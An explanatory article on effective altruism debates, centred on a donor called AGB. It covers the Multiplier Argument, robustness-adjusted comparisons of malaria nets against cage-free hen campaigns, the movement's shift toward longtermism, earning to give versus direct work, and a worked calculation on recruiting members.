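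Other doubts change AMF's value, but often not by enough to change the decision. If humanity is likely to die out within ten years, preventing extinction is urgent, and a child saved today may get 10 more years of life instead of 60. AMF is then worth six times as much in the safer world. With a one in ten chance of the more dangerous world and a multiplier of 1,000 if it is real, AMF would need to be worth more than 111 times as much in the safer world to be the better choice.

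AGB's reason for rejecting hedonism could make a bigger difference. If saving lives matters mainly because people want to live, that reason doesn't apply to people who don't yet exist, because they have no such wish. The view that makes saving a child matter most would therefore remove most of the multiplier for a longtermist who relies on the happiness of trillions of future people.

Work to reduce extinction risk would still protect the roughly 8 billion people alive now, who do want to live. If a $1 million project cuts the risk by one in ten million, it saves 800 of them in expectation, at $1,250 each, which is cheaper than AMF. If it cuts the risk by one in ten billion, it saves less than one, and AMF is far better. On this view too, the choice depends on how much the project reduces the risk.

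### Comparing options at equal robustness

Even where the Multiplier Argument is valid, the donor still needs an estimate of the multiplier. AGB gives less weight to estimates that aren't robust, meaning they might not hold up under closer investigation, because EA has found that interventions usually look worse the more people examine them. Most animal welfare interventions are advocacy, and AGB thinks advocates tend to heavily overrate advocacy.

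AGB therefore tries to compare options with equally robust evidence. For a donor who is comfortable with the evidence for animal campaigns, the fair comparison is with the best global health option they could find under the same looser standard of evidence, rather than with AMF. That option's estimated cost-effectiveness will be much higher than AMF's.

AGB quantified this, starting from an estimate by the blogger titotal. In *Explaining the discrepancies in cost effectiveness ratings* (2024), titotal rebuilt Rethink Priorities' cost-effectiveness estimate for campaigns pressing companies to stop caging hens. Past campaigns moved about 42 hens out of cages per dollar, and titotal lowered this figure to 25 because future campaigns would probably be less effective. Each move spared a hen pain equal to about 0.24 disability-adjusted life years (DALYs; one DALY is a lost year of healthy life).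 If a hen's pain counts a third as much as a human's, $1,000 averted about 2,000 DALYs. The same amount given to AMF averted about 20, so the campaigns were about 100 times as effective.

AGB made two adjustments:

- **Future campaigns.** Open Philanthropy, a large EA funder, thought that new money would do only 20% as much good as past campaigns had done, whereas titotal had assumed 60%. AGB deferred to Open Philanthropy, which cut the lead from 100 to about 33.
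- **Advocacy for global health.** AGB estimated that another dollar for Giving What We Can, to which AGB donates, does about 10 times as much good as a dollar for top charities, because it persuades other people to give. That cut the lead from 33 to about 3.3.

Estimates of the second adjustment vary. Tan (2024), in *GWWC's Giving Multiplier*, estimated a multiplier of around 13 for extra funding in 2025, which would leave animal welfare 2.6 times ahead, though Tan later updated the calculation. *Giving multiplier of Giving What We Can* gives a range of 8.3 to 9.2 for 2023 and 2024, and implies that Giving What We Can's own estimate was about 6.3, which would leave animal welfare 5.3 times ahead.

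Using a fundraiser as the comparison is also a problem, because someone could raise money for animal charities too. If that worked equally well, the factor of 10 would cancel out. AGB's other example, advocacy to eliminate lead poisoning, avoids this problem because it is specific to health. AGB had seen claims of a 5 to 20 times multiplier for it, but had not looked into them in nearly as much detail.

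St. Jules mostly agreed with the reasoning that led to 3.3, but thought the starting figure was plausibly too low for a hedonist. Rethink Priorities had counted a year of "disabling" pain as 2 to 10 DALYs, and St. Jules was more sympathetic to about 50. The DALY scale comes from surveys of people who mostly aren't hedonists, and who may value a healthy life for much more than its pleasures. Disabling pain makes up 80% of the benefit to hens, so replacing the midpoint of 6 with 50 would raise AGB's 3.3 to about 23. Vasco Grilo, who weighted severe pain even more heavily, made the same reduction for future campaigns as AGB and got a lead of about 1,500, which would still be about 150 if divided by 10.

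Other choices would favour global health. When titotal weighted animals by their number of neurons, the campaigns came out about level with AMF, even before AGB's adjustments. AGB also left out two considerations that are hard to quantify: animal advocates get little feedback, since "we can't ask the animals how they feel", and a person saved by a charity can go on to help others. AGB was considering that help only over the next generation or so. *Seeking Ripple Effects*, another post from the debate week, presents strong longtermism as one of two main ways to resist prioritising the reduction of suffering.

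AGB did not treat 3.3 as final. Rethink Priorities and Open Philanthropy may have been cautious enough that further research would not lower their estimates. Overall, AGB guessed that animal welfare wins if one assumes hedonism, and saw no grounds for arguing with people who give to it on that basis. The case for global health therefore still depends on AGB's view that human lives are worth more if hedonism is false.

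All these figures concern animal welfare, and AGB does not seem to have published one for any longtermist project. Dividing by 10 would matter less if the claimed advantage were very large. A project that saved lives at $10 each, as in the more hopeful of the two earlier extinction examples, would be 550 times as cost-effective as AMF, and still 55 times as cost-effective as global health advocacy that is 10 times as good as AMF.

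But those two options are not equally robust, because Giving What We Can is able to count pledges and donations, while nobody can observe the change in extinction risk. A donor who accepts such weak evidence should also be willing to consider more speculative health projects, and AGB acknowledged that the best global health options might be more than 10 times as good as top charities.

### Backing a long shot

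AGB is cautious about shaky estimates but still open to some risky projects, such as the earlier example of a new charity with a 40% chance of doing twice the usual good. AGB could imagine backing a charity with a much lower expected value, depending on the upside, provided the founders can detect failure and stop. With the same made-up costs as before, $100,000 for the trial and $900,000 more after a success, a 9% chance of success is roughly enough to match the best available use of the money. Without the option to stop, the same charity would do less than a fifth as much good per dollar as that best use.

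AGB has been happy to give "risky" money to founders who can be trusted to monitor their work and to stop or change course. Without that trust, AGB usually gives nothing.

This approach suits some doubts about animal campaigns. The estimate titotal used assumed that companies would keep 64% of their cage-free promises, and donors can check this and stop giving if too few companies follow through. No trial will settle whether hedonism is true or how much a project lowered the risk of extinction, so a donor with those doubts can't count on learning enough to stop in time.

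## AGB's response to effective altruism's move toward longtermism

In 2010 AGB saw Toby Ord, an Oxford academic, on a British politics programme. Ord was giving away everything he earned above £18,000 and encouraging others to give 10%. AGB liked the idea but thought, "Pity it'll never catch on." Ten years later Ord published *The Precipice*, a book about threats to humanity's survival, and by then much of the effective altruism movement had also turned its attention to such threats.

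### Money, attention and careers

The movement's shift toward longtermism was clearer in what it talked about than in where its money went. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, supplied about 60% of the movement's funding in 2021. Global health and development had received more of Open Philanthropy's money than any other cause since 2012, and it still ranked first in grants made from January 2021 into 2022, though risks from advanced AI had become a closer second. Criminal justice reform and farm animal welfare came next, and neither is mainly about the far future.

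The movement's teaching materials and career advice leaned much further toward longtermism. By one reader's page count, AI took up 45.7% of the material on causes in the second edition of the *EA Handbook*, and more than half of its article on global poverty covered reasons someone might not choose that cause. Three of the five cause sections in the introductory course for students were about longtermism. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which supports the movement's local groups and conferences, judged the groups it funded largely by how many members reached the interview stage for jobs or degrees in priority areas. CEA based its list of those areas on the advice of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation whose top recommendations were mostly longtermist. In March 2025, 80,000 Hours said it would focus even more on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at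 most kinds of work.

None of this shows that the shift was a mistake. A movement that promises to follow the best arguments should change its priorities when the arguments change. One participant in a 2022 debate on the Forum thought it would be fine for EA to become "just longtermism" if the case was strong enough. Another participant was puzzled that the introductory course seemed to include no critiques of longtermism, even in the week on what the movement might be missing.

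### Where AGB's money went

AGB's 2023 retrospective on ten years of earning to give reported household donations of about £1.5 million, or 46% of gross income. About half went to global poverty, 45% to building the EA community, and 5% to everything else. AMF, GiveWell's funds, Giving What We Can, and 80,000 Hours had each received close to £250,000.

That 5% is about £75,000, so AGB had given little directly to work on the far future. But AGB had given a large sum to 80,000 Hours, which was steering people towards that work. In the retrospective, AGB described the community money as going to the people who had pointed out that AGB should be doing far more for the Global South, not as a bet on longtermism. The split varied from year to year because AGB adjusted the community donations to what other funders were doing.

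AGB mainly objected to how the movement had come to treat donors. The columnist David Brooks had warned that someone who goes into finance to fight malaria will gradually become "more hedge fund, less malaria", because people grow to resemble those around them. AGB broadly agreed, and saw the EA community as the remedy, since people can choose to spend time with those who give more than they do. Knowing other traders who donated over 65% of their income made AGB ask, "why can't I?"

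As people in EA came to treat earning to give as odd, the remedy stopped working. AGB felt tempted to reply that if the movement thought the money was worthless, AGB would keep it. AGB admitted to giving in to this temptation somewhat around 2021, and to needing some distance from the community to stay motivated.

The movement's leaders were also saying that they were short of talented people, not money. AGB started saving more in response, because a job at an EA organisation might mean a pay cut of well over half, and AGB would not have felt comfortable taking one without a large reserve. AGB stayed in finance, so advice meant to move people into direct work seems mainly to have delayed AGB's donations. By 2023 AGB had noticed a change of tone, as organisations could not raise the money they needed, and AGB planned to shift back from saving to giving.

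A reader who works on climate and air quality criticised longtermism itself, saying that the move away from global health had meant relying less on randomised trials and more on arguments that nobody can test. The reader thought that a group's shared assumptions then decide which arguments it finds convincing. AGB had written that reasoning in EA was generally worse than at work, but did not defend the claim there or blame longtermism for it.

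### Money or people

Whether the movement was right to play down earning to give depends partly on what a good employee is worth compared with a donation. In a later comment, AGB proposed valuing an employee at the cost of attracting that kind of person or the value of their work, whichever is lower. For example, clean water is worth thousands of dollars a year to AGB, who would still refuse to pay $1,000 for a year's supply because it is available for far less.

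Surveys that ask charities how much they value their staff can miss the cost of replacing them. Suppose a researcher's work is worth $1 million a year to an organisation, which could hire someone equally good for $150,000. A donor who gives $150,000 then does as much for the organisation as the researcher does. AGB thought that if an organisation could use more money to raise salaries, the replacement cost would rarely exceed the low six figures, except for unusual combinations of skills such as those needed to lead a central EA organisation. AGB's household had given about £150,000 a year on average, which is in that range.

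AGB suspected that many apparent shortages of talent were really shortages of money. Some people never apply for a job because it pays too little, but they rarely say so, since turning down important work over pay is "very low-status" in EA. The exception is an organisation that already pays as much as it can without attracting disapproval. More money won't bring it better applicants, so a good applicant can be very valuable to it. AGB thought Open Philanthropy was roughly in that position.

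AGB limited the argument to organisations that spend money on hiring people to produce their results. AMF spends money on nets, so a shortage of researchers does little to limit what it can do with a donation. This difference may help explain why earning to give lost prestige as longtermism gained it. Work on extinction risk is largely research and policy, which require rare skills that buying nets does not.

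Even where people are scarcer than money, discouraging donors helps only if they then do something more useful. AGB thought that for graduates with similar backgrounds the realistic choice was usually between "banker who donates" and "banker", with "doctor" a less likely alternative. AGB also doubted that even 20% of people earning to give would rather be doing something more directly meaningful. If AGB is right, the movement could lose a lot of donations and gain few new researchers.

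Jeff Kaufman, another long-standing donor, was asked in *AMA earning to give* whether it had been a mistake to de-emphasise earning to give. Kaufman thought the answer depended on the date, replying "How many years back?" and recalling a time when a lot of clearly important work was badly short of money. Kaufman also thought that giving through funds after Open Philanthropy arrived had probably done less good than giving independently as a fairly well-connected donor could have. Giving independently would have taken extra time and energy that Kaufman had not wanted to put in.

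### Whom the movement's institutions serve

CEA said in *CEA will continue to take a principles first approach to EA* that it would keep promoting the movement's general principles. In the discussion, AGB raised what CEA owes to the people in the movement, and apparently wrote that if CEA could not or would not meet that obligation, it "should change its name". Another commenter found this confusing and replied that a centre for senior citizens exists to help its members, but CEA is the Centre for Effective Altruism, not for effective altruists, and exists to advance an idea.

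The commenter thinks CEA is free to follow the arguments wherever they lead, even if most members don't. But if CEA also speaks for the members, those who still fund bed nets have a claim on it, even if longtermism is correct. AGB had also discussed renaming the whole movement and was open to a better name, but thought "Global Priorities community" would put off people who already found EA cold and "Spock-like". In AGB's experience, promising newcomers who held back usually objected more to the framing than to the content.

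In none of these remarks does AGB judge whether the movement was right to give the far future more weight.

### Recruiting for a cause that may change

Ryan Carey, who had recruited friends to EA as a student, described the same tension from the leaders' side. Carey's *How the Haste Consideration turned out to be wrong* reassesses Matt Wage's argument that recruiting people early is very important in a fast-growing movement. Growth had slowed from over 50% a year around 2010 to about 10% by 2018–2020, and Carey thought that early recruiting mainly made the movement reach its eventual size sooner. Recruiting also gets harder once you have recruited your closest friends, and the people you recruit may not change their minds when you do. Carey wrote that EA had told its members that their job was to help answer a question, yet when its leaders turned to what they now saw as higher priorities,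 members complained that the new message did not represent them.

AGB replied that this last point was an argument for recruiting. Suppose that in 2015 you can spend a year either working on cause P or recruiting, and that a year of recruiting produces two years of work by people as able as you. By 2020 you have moved to cause Q, which you think is 10 times as valuable, but only 25% of your recruits have followed. They contribute half a year of work on Q, which is worth five years on P. Recruiting therefore did five times as much good as direct work, when you had expected only twice as much.

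This count leaves out the recruits who stayed with P, as AGB pointed out. Including them changes the result considerably. With a year's work on P as the unit, the totals for different retention rates are:

| Recruits who follow you to Q | Counting only work on Q | Counting work on P too |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2 | 2.18 |
| 5% | 1 | 2.9 |
| 10% | 2 | 3.8 |
| 25% | 5 | 6.5 |
| 50% | 10 | 11 |

A year of direct work on P scores 1, so if only work on Q counts, the break-even rate is 5%. At AGB's 25%, Q has to be at least twice as good as P. AGB acknowledged that the result would reverse if 99% of recruits failed to follow, but thought this implausible. Even at 99%, recruiting still scores higher than direct work if those recruits carry on working on P, since the total never falls below 2. Recruiting scores lower only if most of the recruits give up altogether.

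The tenfold figure is the recruiter's opinion, and the recruiter has already changed their mind once. If they were right the first time and Q is worthless, the quarter who followed them have wasted their effort, but the rest have done a year and a half of work on P, which is still more than the single year of direct work. The members Carey found frustrating therefore also limit the loss if the leaders are wrong. A donor who never left P can take some comfort from the same calculation, as long as most of the recruits stay too.

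Carey said that AGB's point had changed his thinking a lot, and he added a note to the post saying that recruits' slowness to change their views does not by itself refute Wage's argument. But he still thought recruiting was "a pretty bad way to deal with uncertainty". He wrote that recruits change their views only a little, and that recruiting hardens the recruiter's own views and takes up time they could have spent thinking. He did not give the rough numbers AGB had asked for.

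Carey's conclusion looks stronger if the alternative to recruiting is waiting to donate rather than working on P. Someone who saves a year's donations in 2015 can give them all to Q in 2020, which is worth 10 on the same scale if their donations do as much good as their work would. Recruiting matches that only if about 44% of recruits follow to Q, or 50% if work on P no longer counts. However, the saver might not go through with the donation, as AGB's temptation around 2021 to keep the money shows.

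The retention rate also depends on whom you recruit and what you ask of them. If CEA rewards local groups for sending members into longtermist careers, the groups have a reason to look for people who already lean toward longtermism. More of these recruits will follow the leaders to Q, but fewer will still be working on P if Q was a mistake. Giving What We Can asks for donations, which are easier to redirect than careers. Its pledge covered only global poverty when AGB signed it in 2013, but since late 2014 members have been able to give to any cause. A donor who changes their mind can send next month's money somewhere else, while a malaria researcher who wants to work on AI may need years of retraining.
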